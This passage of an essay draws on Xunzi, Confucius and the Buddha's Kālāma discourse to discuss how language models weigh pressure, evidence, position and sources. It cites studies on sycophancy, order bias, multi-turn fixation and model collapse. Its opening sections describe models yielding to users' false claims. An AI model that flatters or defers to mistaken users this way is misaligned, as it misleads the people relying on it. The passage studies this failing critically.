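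Yielding to pressure and updating seem to rely on many of the same neurons (small processing units in the network). When the researchers picked out the 50 neurons that contributed most to each behaviour on the misconception questions, 32 to 45 of them were the same, depending on the model. But reducing yielding doesn't always reduce updating. On questions about obscure people and works, training Llama-3.1 to resist pressure cut its yielding by 41.9 points and raised its updating by about 10.

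A similar trade-off appears in much stronger models. Shapira and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 multiple-choice questions along with a sentence endorsing an answer the model wouldn't otherwise have given. The sentence came either from the user or from a source the prompt presented as trustworthy, such as an expert, a textbook or a tool. Opus 5 adopted the endorsed answer 21 per cent of the time when the user endorsed it and 27 per cent when the trustworthy source did. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78 and 98 per cent.

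Half of the suggestions in this comparison were correct, so Opus 5 accepted at most 54 per cent of the trustworthy sources' good corrections, and Sonnet 5 accepted at least 96 per cent of their errors. Judged by results, Opus 5 rejected too many good corrections and Sonnet 5 accepted too many errors. A test of sycophancy alone would make Opus 5 look far better than Sonnet 5.

Shapira and colleagues argue that a model is right to change its answer if the evidence available at the time supports the change, even if that evidence turns out to be misleading and the new answer is wrong, because the model can't see the answer key. This seems right, and it makes Sonnet 5's deference to textbooks easier to defend than its deference to users. It also makes Opus 5's reluctance to follow textbooks harder to defend.

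When the researchers told models not to defer to the user, the models became less willing to follow both the user and trustworthy sources, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87 for the frontier models). In two smaller models, the researchers zeroed out 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported sycophancy. Sycophancy fell and the models' other abilities stayed largely intact, but the models also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources.

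Another of their experiments casts doubt on the idea that models agree in order to please whoever is reading. When told that only an independent grader would see the answer, the models followed the user's false suggestions about as often as before. They seemed to give the user's claim too much weight as evidence, though preference training may still have created the habit. The researchers found no consistent sign that flattery about someone's conduct has the same internal cause, so fixing factual sycophancy may not reduce the flattery that Cheng and colleagues studied.

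A model can also be both overconfident in its first answer and too easily swayed by criticism. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found that models were more confident in an answer, and less likely to change it, when they could see that they had already given it. Yet they also gave far more weight to advice against their answer than to advice in its favour, in a way that doesn't fit Bayes' rule. This suggests that after an objection, an assistant should work the problem out again without looking at its earlier answer or the user's, and only then compare the results.

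### Admitting a mistake

Suppose an assistant has told a man that he can take his painkillers every four hours, and he replies that the packet gives the interval as six. The assistant should admit that four hours was wrong and confirm that six is right, citing the packet as the authority. It should then deal with the consequences of its mistake, which matters far more to him than an apology. He may already have taken too many tablets, so the assistant should ask how many he has had and when, and tell him what to do if he is over the limit.

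The assistant should also say that it has changed its answer. If it just writes "every six hours" in its next reply, it is glossing over the fault in the way Zixia describes, and the man may not notice that the advice has changed. It should not make excuses either. It can say that it misread a figure if the misreading is visible in the conversation, but a model has no reliable record of why it produced a particular sentence, and inventing a reason would be another mistake.

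OpenAI does most of this well in its account of the GPT-4o update. It says plainly that launching the update was "the wrong call", gives the dates, presents its explanation of the causes as an early assessment, and lists the tests it will change. It says much less about users who had already acted on the model's advice.

Everyone could see the gentleman's error and his correction, as they would an eclipse, but only one user sees an assistant's admission. Thousands of others may have received the same wrong dose and will never hear of the correction. The conversation normally leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the assistant may also repeat the error to the next person who asks. It would then have admitted the mistake without changing its ways, which falls short of the standard in *Analects* 15.30. Only the developer can complete the correction, by collecting reports of errors, fixing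 the model and telling the people affected.

Apologizing too much is also a fault. Confucius says that words should convey their point and no more (15.41), and three sentences of regret before the correct dose only delay it. Zixia's word for glossing over a mistake, *wen*, also means ornament or refinement. An elaborate apology can be this kind of ornament if it makes the speaker look humble but doesn't mention the tablets.

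It is worse to apologise for an answer that was right. An assistant that writes "You're right, I'm sorry for the confusion" and then repeats its answer has contradicted itself. Aristotle's mock-modest man has a similar fault, since he disclaims what he has. The measure of unsupported yielding wouldn't detect this, because it counts only changes of answer. If the packet had listed four hours after all, the assistant should have asked the man to reread the label instead of apologising.

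## Why do minds fix on one side of a matter?

People often have the evidence that would correct them and still fail to take it in. Xunzi tries to explain why in chapter 21 of his book, "Undoing Fixation". He calls this fault *bi*, or fixation, in which one aspect of a matter hides the rest. Some translators prefer "obsession", as in the Chinese Text Project's *Resolving Obsession*, but the literal meaning of *bi*, covering or screening something, is closer to his point.

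Xunzi says the trouble with people is that they fixate on one corner and fail to see the larger pattern. Even the rulers of disordered states and the followers of mistaken schools sincerely want to find what is right. But they grow partial to what they have accumulated, and they dread hearing it criticised or hearing other people's methods praised. He adds that a person whose mind isn't attending can miss black and white in front of his eyes and a thundering drum beside his ear.

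He then lists ten sources of fixation in five opposed pairs: desire and aversion, beginnings and ends, the far and the near, the broad and the shallow, the past and the present. Wherever things differ, he says, they can hide one another. So someone fixated on the past won't recover by attending only to the present.

Xunzi's best examples are other philosophers, each of whom understood something true. Mozi was fixated on usefulness and didn't understand culture. Song Xing was fixated on desire and didn't understand satisfaction. Shen Dao saw law but not worthy people, and Shen Buhai saw the power of position but not knowledge. Hui Shi was fixated on words and overlooked realities. Zhuangzi was fixated on Heaven, the natural course of things, and didn't understand human beings. Xunzi calls each of these one corner of the Way. A person who knows only one corner can't recognise it as a corner,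 so he takes it for the whole and embellishes it, confusing himself and misleading others.

### The balance and the basin of water

Xunzi's sage lays everything out side by side and hangs a balance in the middle, so that no difference can hide another. The balance is the Way, which people come to know through the heart-mind (*xin*, one word for what thinks and feels) when it is empty, unified and still. The heart-mind can have all three qualities while it is thinking, according to the definitions that Stalnaker (2003) translates in *Aspects of Xunzi's Engagement with Early Daoism*.

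- *Emptiness*: the mind never stops storing memories. It is empty when what it has stored doesn't interfere with what it is about to receive.
- *Unity*: the mind is always aware of different things at once. It is unified when it doesn't let one of them interfere with another.
- *Stillness*: the mind never stops moving. It dreams in sleep, wanders when idle and plans when at work. It is still when dreams and fantasies don't disorder its awareness.

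Xunzi's sage stores everything and still responds without prejudice. Stalnaker contrasts this with Zhuangzi, whose perfected person uses the mind like a mirror, "responding but not storing". Xunzi compares the mind to a basin of water. If the basin stands undisturbed, the mud sinks and the water is clear enough to show a person's eyebrows, but the mud is still there, and a light breeze will cloud the water again. Stalnaker thinks everyone is born with these three capacities in rudimentary form, and that they take long practice to develop, probably starting with emptiness.

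People can also allow for a distortion they can't remove. Xunzi says that an ox seen from a mountaintop looks the size of a sheep, but nobody looking for a sheep goes down to fetch it, because people know that distance makes things look smaller. He contrasts this with people who make judgments just when they can't see clearly, such as Juan Shuliang, a timid man who mistook his own shadow for a crouching ghost one moonlit night, ran home and died.

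Xunzi's example of a thinker without fixation is Confucius. *Analects* 9.4 says that Confucius was free of four things: acting on mere conjecture, insisting that matters must be a certain way, stubbornness and self-centredness. (The word for the second is also spelled *bi*, but it is not Xunzi's word for fixation.) The saying doesn't explain how he managed it. Of the four, stubbornness is closest to a lack of emptiness, since a stubborn person lets an old opinion keep out new evidence.

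### Is Xunzi fixated on the Way?

An obvious objection is that Xunzi judges every philosophy by a Confucian standard. He says there is only one Way. Near the end of the chapter he argues that a person could study for a lifetime without covering everything, so learning needs a stopping place, and he puts it at the sage kings of the past. A follower of Mozi could reply that Xunzi is fixated on the sage kings and doesn't understand usefulness. The argument is also circular. People need the Way to judge things properly, but Xunzi says a mind ignorant of the Way will approve of whatever is contrary to it.

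Scholars disagree about how firmly Xunzi held his own standard. As Stalnaker recounts, Lee Yearley reads him as a subtle relativist who stays unattached to his moral judgments, though they look conventional. David Nivison reads him as a moral universalist for whom a clear and tranquil mind is a "common-sense good" rather than the highest religious goal. If Yearley is right, the objection is much weaker. But the end of the chapter, where Xunzi tells students to take the sage kings as their teachers, fits Nivison's reading much better.

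The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related dispute over whether Xunzi's Way is discovered or constructed. If the Way exists whatever people think, relying on it is no more a fixation than relying on an accurate scale, but Xunzi still has to show that his standard is accurate. His reply to Mozi on music is a fair attempt. Mozi's school condemned music as wasteful, and Xunzi answered that it had counted the material costs but overlooked how music brings people into harmony, a benefit that Mozi's followers should weigh too. Xunzi has no comparable argument for stopping at the sage kings, so I think the objection succeeds against his choice of standard. It is much weaker against his advice to lay things out and keep old opinions from blocking new evidence.

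In *Xunzi on Fixations and Their Political Relevance*, the philosopher Franz Mang argues that fixation is a distinctive epistemic vice, roughly a trait that gets in the way of knowledge but doesn't necessarily deserve moral blame. This fits Xunzi's sincere but mistaken rulers. It also makes the idea easier to apply to a language model, since we can ask whether a habit gets in the way of knowledge without deciding whether the model is at fault.

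### Beginnings and ends in language models

Of Xunzi's five pairs, beginnings and ends have the clearest counterparts in models. Many models show position bias, meaning their answers depend on the order of the options.

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,858 pairs of designs for machine-learning experiments. One design in each pair came from a published paper, and the other was almost the same text with a methodological flaw added. Each model picked the sounder design twice, with the order swapped. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66 per cent of single comparisons but in both orders for only 43 per cent of pairs, so its verdict changed with the order in about 46 per cent of pairs. When models were right in only one order, the sound design often came first in that order. Opus 5 was right in both orders for 77.9 per cent of pairs.

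When Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, its explanation identified the planted flaw 92 per cent of the time, yet it chose the flawed design when the order was swapped. One model wrote that leaving certain failures out of a calculation "raises a red flag", then praised the same step when the order was reversed. This is much like Xunzi's man who misses what is in front of his eyes. The numbers overstate the problem for ordinary comparisons, though, because the researchers had removed pairs that were easy for several models, and they estimate that 14 per cent of the remaining pairs weren't valid tests.

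Position bias is much weaker when a question has a clear answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the right answer to multiple-choice questions in each of the four positions in turn. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by only 3.6 percentage points in English, but by 20.8 in Chinese. Models that reasoned at length before answering showed almost no position bias. Ebadian and colleagues also tested reasoning models, and their results may differ because the options they compared were so similar. The designs in *Tampered ML* typically differed in only 2 per cent of their text, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that order matters most when the options are close in quality. In an experiment described in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), people showed stronger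 position bias than AI agents did.

### Committing too early

Models can also fixate on their own first answer. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took tasks that models could do and split the instructions into pieces. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long until Jay is ready for his snowball fight, then reveals at most one fact per message.

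Across 15 models and six kinds of task, splitting the instructions across several messages lowered scores by an average of 39 per cent. The models kept 95.1 per cent of their original score when the same pieces were put into a single message, so the rewording did not cause the drop. The models tended to propose a full answer before they had the facts and then build on it. In coding and maths conversations, the average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. This is a correlation, and some problems may have been more likely to prompt early answers.

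Laban and colleagues also found that models tended to favour the start and end of a conversation and neglect the middle. In one task, the user supplied new documents in each message and the model kept updating a summary. By the eighth message, 20 per cent of the citations were to documents from that message, compared with 8 per cent for those from the second and third.

Newer models have improved only a little. Laban's team retested the effect on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33 per cent, down from 39, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent on Python tasks.

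Researchers disagree about the cause. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) blames the simulated users, who never object to a wrong assumption, so the model takes the next fact as confirmation. This is probably part of the answer, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, found that models stick to their earlier reasoning even when the user explicitly corrects a fact. They attribute 70 to 90 per cent of the errors in long conversations to the model's own previous replies. That figure depends on GPT-4o's classification of the causes and covers only problems the model could usually solve when given all the facts at once.

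### The other pairs

The other items on Xunzi's list have less exact counterparts in AI models. Breadth has a fairly good one in *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), which reports that as lists of options grow longer, models increasingly choose from the early part, even though the right answers are evenly spread.

The near and the far could describe anchoring, in which a number someone has just seen pulls their later estimate toward it. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports that anchoring persisted in 100 simulated negotiations between copies of frontier models. But resisting an anchor isn't always a good sign. Earlier work cited in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) found that models resist anchors when they are confident in a wrong answer, and give way when they are right but unsure.

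The nearest match for the past is a habit that Ebadian and colleagues call "convention as validity". Some models chose the flawed design because it followed common practice in the field. A model that learns from existing text may well treat what is common as correct, but the researchers didn't test this explanation. Skewed training data could also explain why GPT-5.2 depended more on position in Chinese than in English, and is one possible source of political slant.

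Desire and aversion are harder to apply to AI models, because it isn't clear that a model has either. But training pushes models toward some outcomes, and Xunzi's criticism of Mozi describes well what happens when it pushes toward only one. He says that if people treat usefulness as the whole Way, everything becomes a matter of profit. Developers who train a model mainly for users' approval are themselves fixated on one goal, and their model may likewise treat every question as a chance to please and yield to users who are mistaken.

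### Does Xunzi explain these biases?

Xunzi mostly names the causes of fixation without explaining them. His list includes both members of every pair, such as beginnings and ends, so it fits almost any result. A model that favours the first option is fixated on beginnings, and one that favours the last is fixated on ends. Nobody could have used the list to predict which option a model would favour.

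Modern researchers have more specific explanations. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that swapping the order of two candidate summaries flipped the verdicts of four models in 24 to 53 per cent of pairs. It cites evidence that attention, the mechanism by which models relate each word to those before it, favours earlier positions. The machine-learning conference ICLR (2026), which gave Laban and colleagues an outstanding-paper award, pointed to a gap between most training data and the way people use models.

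Xunzi's idea that stored opinions block new evidence is better because it predicts that new evidence should affect a model more when the model can't see its earlier answer. An experiment by Kumaran and colleagues comes close to testing this. Models reconsidered an answer after seeing advice presented as coming from another model. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1 per cent of the time when its first choice was visible and 32.5 per cent when it was hidden. Some of the extra changes were random, since a model may answer the same question differently twice. But when the advice was blank and the first choice was visible, the model never changed its answer.

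Xunzi says people protect their opinions because they dread hearing them criticised, but this motive fits models less well. Chen and colleagues found that a model's final reply resembled its previous one about equally closely whether the conversation ended in a right or a wrong answer. That looks more like indiscriminate copying than like defending a cherished view.

### Turning the remedy into a procedure

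The most literal way to follow Xunzi would be to ask a model to give several estimates and weigh them. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, found that asking for weights as well as estimates increased three measures of error by 2 to 4 percentage points. Whether the weights were then used made almost no difference, so the request for them apparently caused the increase. The model also writes all the estimates in one reply, where each can influence the next.

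Comparing real alternatives in both orders works better. *Hearing the Order* (2025) notes that averaging a model's answers over different orderings consistently reduces position bias, though it takes more computing. Under a stricter rule that accepts only the verdicts that hold in both orders, Opus 4.6 decides 54 per cent of the pairs and gets about 80 per cent of those right, up from 66 per cent. The other 46 per cent go to a person or a further check. Xunzi's observer likewise allows for a known distortion when judging the ox on the plain. Having the model score each design separately removes order effects completely, but Ebadian and colleagues found that this made every model 4 to 19 percentage points less accurate than a single comparison did, which supports Xunzi's advice to lay things side by side.

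Emptiness is more complicated because there are two ways to stop an old answer from interfering. Zhuangzi's way is not to store the answer, and Xunzi's is to store it but not let it interfere. Laban and colleagues tested versions of both on four of their tasks, with these average scores.

| How the user gives the facts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, in the original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
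| All at once, as a list of pieces | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, then all of them again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece per message, repeating the earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Repeating all the facts at the end of the conversation helped GPT-4o, but it still scored 14 points lower than when it read the same list without the earlier conversation. The researchers therefore advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to summarise their requests and start a new chat with the summary.

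Forgetting has its own costs. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of long dialogues, reports that removing the assistant's earlier replies reduced errors that it had introduced itself, but that keeping them helped it remember inconspicuous constraints. Chen and colleagues try to get both benefits through training. The model sees the whole conversation, and part of its reward is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*),

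where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the original model would have given to the *i*th token of the reply if it had received all the facts in one message. The reward is high when the reply is one that the model might have given without its earlier mistakes. Chen and colleagues report that this works better than standard fine-tuning, and that training on maths also helps with code.

This is close to Xunzi's emptiness, and a fair test would compare it with a fresh start. Researchers could run the same conversations both ways and count how many early mistakes the model corrects and how many useful early details it keeps. If Xunzi is right, the trained model should correct about as many mistakes as a model that starts fresh, and keep more of the details.

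Stillness is the hardest of the three to turn into a procedure. Reducing the randomness in a model's output is not equivalent, because when Laban and colleagues set it to zero, the gap between the best and worst runs of the same split task was still around 30 points.

These steps don't in themselves make a model's judgement balanced. Opus 4.6 chose the flawed design in both orders for about 11 per cent of pairs, and a model that mistakes convention for soundness can make that mistake consistently. Other models became much more accurate when Ebadian and colleagues told them what kind of flaw to look for, but that is possible only when someone already knows this.

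## When should an assistant trust tradition, authority or a source?

An assistant that makes the same mistake every time can't find it by comparing its own answers. It needs outside help, so it has to decide whom to trust. The Kālāmas, the people of the town of Kesaputta, bring this problem to the Buddha in AN 3.65. Wandering teachers keep passing through, each praising his own doctrine and scorning the others. The Kālāmas ask which teachers are telling the truth and which are lying.

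The Buddha tells the Kālāmas that they have good reason to doubt, and names ten grounds that aren't enough to go by. Thanissaro Bhikkhu, in *Kalama Sutta*, translates them as reports, legends, traditions and scripture; logical conjecture, inference, analogies, agreement through pondering views and probability; and the thought that someone "is our teacher". The Kālāmas should take up a quality when they know for themselves that it is skilful and blameless, that the wise praise it, and that it leads to welfare and happiness when people act on it. They should abandon qualities of the opposite kind. The Buddha applies these four tests to greed, and the Kālāmas agree that a greedy person kills, steals and lies, and that this leads to harm.

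### Is it a charter of free inquiry?

The ten grounds don't give much support to the many modern readers who take the discourse as permission to believe only what they have checked for themselves. The translator Soma Thera subtitled his version "The Buddha's Charter of Free Enquiry", but about half of the grounds, such as inference and analogy, are ways of thinking for oneself, and the Buddha rates them no higher than scripture. The Kālāmas also have to rely on other people for the third test, which requires them to find out what the wise praise. Thanissaro explains this as a precaution against bias, in which people judge a teaching by its results and then compare their judgment with the experience of the wise.

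Bhikkhu Bodhi argues in *A Look at the Kalama Sutta* that the Buddha spoke this way because the Kālāmas weren't yet his disciples. He taught them that greed and hatred do harm, which they could confirm in their own lives, and asked only for provisional trust. Someone who finds this teaching sound gains confidence in the teacher, and may then accept what he says about things ordinary people can't verify, such as rebirth. Most of us come to trust a doctor in much the same way. But a teacher who is right about hatred may still be wrong about rebirth, just as Socrates' craftsmen knew their trades but little else.

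Evans (2007) goes further in *Doubting the Kālāma-Sutta*, pointing out that the Kālāmas ask *who* speaks the truth, and never ask what the truth is or how to find it. They end by committing themselves to the Buddha rather than setting out to investigate. The Buddha applies his tests to attitudes and actions rather than doctrines. Evans also finds the third test circular, because people who don't know whom to trust would have to ask the wise who the wise are. The fourth test can't be a proper experiment, because nobody should kill to find out what results, and the Buddha taught that many results arrive only in later lives.

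Evans seems right that the discourse isn't a general theory of knowledge. But the circularity is less serious than it looks, because people can often judge a teacher's conduct before they know whether his doctrine is true, as the Buddha recommends in MN 95.

### The row of blind men

In MN 95 a student named Kapadika asks the Buddha about the ancient hymns of the brahmans, the priestly class, who hold that only the hymns are true and everything else is worthless. The Buddha asks whether any living brahman says "I know this, I see this". Kapadika answers that none does, and that neither their teachers back through seven generations nor the seers who composed the hymns said it. The Buddha compares them to a row of blind men, each holding on to the one in front.

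Kapadika answers that the brahmans also rely on unbroken tradition. The Buddha then names five grounds for belief that can lead to either truth or falsehood: conviction, liking, unbroken tradition, reasoning by analogy, and agreement through pondering views. People have held false beliefs with firm conviction and doubted true ones. So a person who cares about the truth shouldn't conclude from any of the five that "only this is true". He should say "this is my conviction", or that he holds it from tradition, and claim no more than that. The Buddha calls this safeguarding the truth. Thanissaro Bhikkhu observes in *Canki Sutta* that Kapadika does this himself at the end, when he says only that he and the others like the Buddha's answers and agree with them.

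Evans illustrates safeguarding with the sentence "I believe it is raining in northeast Spain", which is true if the speaker is sincere, whatever the weather there. If that were all safeguarding required, it would be too easy, since an assistant could put "I believe" in front of every sentence and never be wrong. The Buddha's version is more useful because the speaker also says what kind of grounds the belief has, such as tradition, so the listener knows what to ask next.

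To go beyond safeguarding the truth, a person finds a teacher and watches him for any greed, aversion or delusion that might lead him to say "I know" when he doesn't, or to urge others to do something that harms them in the long run. If the person finds none, he places conviction in the teacher, listens, remembers the teaching, works out its meaning and weighs it. Trust comes early in this sequence, before most of the work. Watching a teacher also takes time, whereas an assistant usually has a few seconds to judge a website. Evans mentions a story in which a king's spies pass as holy men, and the Buddha says that only long association shows whether someone is genuine.

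### Confucius and the old rites

Confucius is much warmer toward tradition. In *Analects* 7.1 he says that he transmits and does not innovate, and that he trusts and loves antiquity. In 7.20 he says that he was not born with knowledge, but loves antiquity and seeks it diligently. *Transmitting and Innovating in Confucius* (2012) argues that this transmission involved much more than his work on the classics, and connects it with filial piety, the respect owed to parents and ancestors.

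He had a reason for his trust that the Buddha's argument doesn't address. Eno explains that Confucians thought the rites had developed by trial and error under generations of wise rulers. Such a tradition doesn't depend on its first teacher having seen the truth, because later generations can correct it. Still, a practice may survive because it suits the people in charge, so a long history is only moderate evidence that it is good.

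Confucius was also careful about evidence. He says in 3.9 that he can describe the rites of the Xia and Yin dynasties, but that their descendants' states have too few documents and learned men to confirm his account. This is very close to safeguarding the truth. In 2.18 he advises a pupil to listen widely, set aside what is doubtful and speak cautiously about the rest. He is less cautious in 2.23, where he says that one can know how each dynasty changed the rites of the one before, and can even foretell the rites of a hundred generations to come.

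Confucius did not transmit every traditional practice. Ritual called for a linen cap, but he accepted the newer silk one because it was thriftier. He refused to follow the new fashion of bowing at the top of the steps instead of at the bottom, because he thought it arrogant (Analects 9.3). He says in 2.11 that the person fit to teach keeps the old warm and so comes to know the new.

Mencius said it would be better to have no *Book of Documents* than to believe all of it (7B3). He rejected a passage in which a good king's victory spilled enough blood to float wooden pestles, because he thought so good a king would have met little resistance. This is poor source criticism, because he threw out the evidence that didn't fit his opinion of the king.

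Aristotle says we should attend to the unproved sayings of experienced and older people no less than to proofs (*Ethics* 1143b11–13). He also quotes Hesiod's view that the best man works everything out himself, the next best listens to good advice, and the man who does neither is useless (1095b10–13). But he trusts experience rather than age itself. In the *Politics* he says that people generally seek what is good, not what their forefathers did, and cites the old Greek custom of buying brides as one they were right to drop (1268b39–1269a4).

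### What could a model know for itself?

Almost everything a language model learns in its first stage of training is testimony. People also depend on testimony to some extent. Marchal and colleagues note that nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so we all rely on scientists, journalists and other experts. But a person who reads that fire burns has usually touched something hot, and can use such experiences to judge what else to believe.

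A model comes closest to observing something for itself when it runs code. If a user asks whether a function handles leap years, the assistant can run it on 29 February 2028 and see the result, though it learns only about the dates it tried. A proof checker such as Lean can cover every date, provided somebody has specified the rule correctly.

Opening a source is weaker than checking a claim firsthand, because the assistant still relies on testimony, but it relies on fewer people. Suppose a news story reports that coffee prevents dementia. The assistant opens the study and finds that the researchers only followed people who already drank coffee, so something else about those people might explain the result. The assistant still has to trust the researchers, but it no longer has to trust the journalist.

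None of this helps much with the qualities the Kālāmas were asked to examine. A model can't learn from its own life what anger does to a person. But it can ask questions that people can answer from their own experience, as the Buddha did with the villagers. If a man asks whether to keep up a grudge against his brother, an assistant can ask him what the last two years of it have been like.

### How models weigh their sources

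On most questions an assistant has to judge between sources, and experiments show that it often judges them by the wrong signs. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or event, and measured how much a model's choice shifted when the tables were attributed to invented sources. The models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and 11 of the 13 ranked both above private individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulation and users with more followers.

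This ranking is a sensible starting point, but repetition overturned it. When the researchers printed one social media user's table twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's version. The repeat shifted their choices by an average of 30 percentage points, compared with 6 points when a second user vouched for a table printed only once. Soma Thera translates the first of the Buddha's ten grounds as "what has been acquired by repeated hearing", which fits this mistake well.

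The models had it backwards, because a second source can add evidence and a second copy can't. Suppose three websites each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70 per cent of the time, and all three say yes. If they worked independently and neither answer was likelier beforehand, the odds in favour of yes are

(0.7/0.3)³ ≈ 12.7 to 1,

or about 93 per cent. If two of them copied the first, the probability is still 70 per cent. An assistant that finds the same sentence on three sites should therefore look for where it first appeared.

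Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Schuster and colleagues then trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer with and without the repeated table. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by up to 79 per cent and kept most of the original ranking. The experiment was limited to models from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers read off each choice without letting the model reason first.

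Position in a search can matter more than repetition. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built an artificial internet of 15,476 articles about invented people and events, so that models couldn't answer from memory. They put the truth in several independent articles and a single false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 18.2 per cent and o3's from 48.4 to 16.7. GPT-5 made an average of 6.6 searches and page visits with the false article and 6.5 without it, so it hardly looked any further, and the models' stated confidence stayed high. People using the same search tool scored 98 per cent without the false article and 93 with it, though the sample was small.

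In the first experiment, the models favored a repeated claim over a better source, and in the second, they favored a single article over several that contradicted it. The models probably gave too much weight to whatever text was in front of them, and in the second experiment they rarely looked for the other articles. The tests used only a plain prompt, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. A simple rule, such as requiring a second independent source before answering, might help a lot.

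Models do better at judging motives, at least in simple cases. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compared them with a mathematical model of a sensible listener. The listener assumes that a speaker who recommends something is trying to increase

*λR*_L + (1 − *λ*)*R*_S,

where *R*_L is what the listener gains, *R*_S is what the speaker gains, and *λ* is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for pure self-interest to 1 for pure altruism. A friend with nothing to gain deserves more trust than a stranger on a commission of $1,000. In short scenarios like this, the judgments of GPT-4o matched the ideal listener's closely, with a correlation of 0.91.

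When the researchers then used transcripts of 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, the correlation fell below 0.2 for all three models tested. Adding a one-sentence instruction to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised it in most cases, to 0.31 at best. So the models could discount a sales pitch but often failed to do so when it was part of a chatty video.

The Buddha's examination of a teacher covers delusion, which is a fault of competence, as well as greed and aversion, which are faults of motive. Competence matters because a sincere friend with nothing to sell can still be completely wrong about vitamins, but Wu and colleagues leave it for future work.

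Better sources can make up for weaker reasoning. In tests with DeepSeek models, *SourceBench* (2026) found that a model without extended reasoning did better with a good search tool than a reasoning model did with a poor one. This fits Confucius's remark that he got nothing from a day and night of thinking. Developers could go further and restrict an assistant to a canon of approved sources. However, *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) notes that a curated collection can't cover every question, while the open web covers nearly everything at very uneven quality.

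### When models learn from models

The row of blind men fits models that learn from text written by other models even better. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines "model collapse" as the decline in performance when developers train each new generation on more and more AI-generated data. One cause is that samples can miss rare facts. If one sentence in a thousand mentions a rare disease, a random sample of 1,000 sentences will miss it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A model trained only on that sample can't learn about the disease, and neither can a model trained only on its output.

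It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that even 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grows. But Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models and found that some synthetic text helped. With a large amount of training data, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same prediction error five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Models trained only on textbooks that another model had written from keywords did notably worse. This fits the Buddha's point, since a rephrased page still passes on what its human author knew, whereas the textbooks had no human author. But the study covered a single generation, and it measured how well models predicted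 text, not whether what they said was true.

Checking against a source can also help. *It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained entirely on AI-written text, with the factual parts tied to passages from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. A fifth of the training questions called for a refusal, a correction or a hedge. When asked about subjects from those articles, the largest model got 82 per cent of its checkable claims right, about the same share as OLMoE, which was trained on roughly a hundred times as much text, mostly from the web.

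When asked about 600 subjects outside its training articles, the synthetic model declined to answer 67 per cent of the time, while OLMoE declined 7 per cent of the time. But when the synthetic model did answer, 62 per cent of its checkable claims were right, compared with 81 per cent for OLMoE. OLMoE had less reason to decline, because its training data probably covered many of these subjects.

The same developers taught their models to mark steps in their reasoning as certain or uncertain, which is a sort of mechanical safeguarding of the truth. The largest model scored 0.50 for factual accuracy when most of its marks were "certain" and 0.41 when most were "uncertain". The marks were therefore somewhat informative, but a reader couldn't rely on them much. A label showing where a claim came from would be easier to check.

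### An answer that states its grounds

Suppose a woman writes that her mother wants to stir honey into the porridge of her ten-month-old son. The grandmother gave honey to all six of her own children at that age, and the jar has gone grainy. Is it safe? An assistant with access to the web might reply:

> I wouldn't give him honey before his first birthday. I've just opened your national health service's page on feeding babies, and it advises against it because honey can contain bacteria that cause infant botulism, which is rare but serious. The graininess is only sugar crystallising. I'm saying that from general knowledge and haven't looked it up, but it doesn't change the advice. Your mother's six children were fine, as most babies would be, so her experience can't rule out a rare illness.

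The answer draws on an authority, unchecked memory and a family's tradition, and the woman can tell which part comes from which. It also explains why the authority should be trusted over the tradition here. If honey made one baby in 10,000 ill (an invented figure), a family with six children would have a 99.94 per cent chance of seeing no case. A health service that collects reports from a whole country can see a risk that the grandmother couldn't. By the Buddha's test of a teacher, the grandmother has no greed or ill will, and her only fault is that she doesn't know about the risk.

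The grounds an assistant gives must also be its real ones. It may say that it has opened a page only if it has. If the page won't load, the assistant should say that it is relying on memory and give the same advice, because waiting two months for honey does the baby no harm. The Buddha leaves the Kālāmas with a similar argument. If there is a life after death, a person free of hatred can expect a good one, and if there isn't, that person still lives at ease now. Advice like this is sound whichever source is right, but an assistant can give it only when being cautious does little harm. A parent deciding whether to vaccinate the same baby runs a risk either way, and so has to find out which source to believe.

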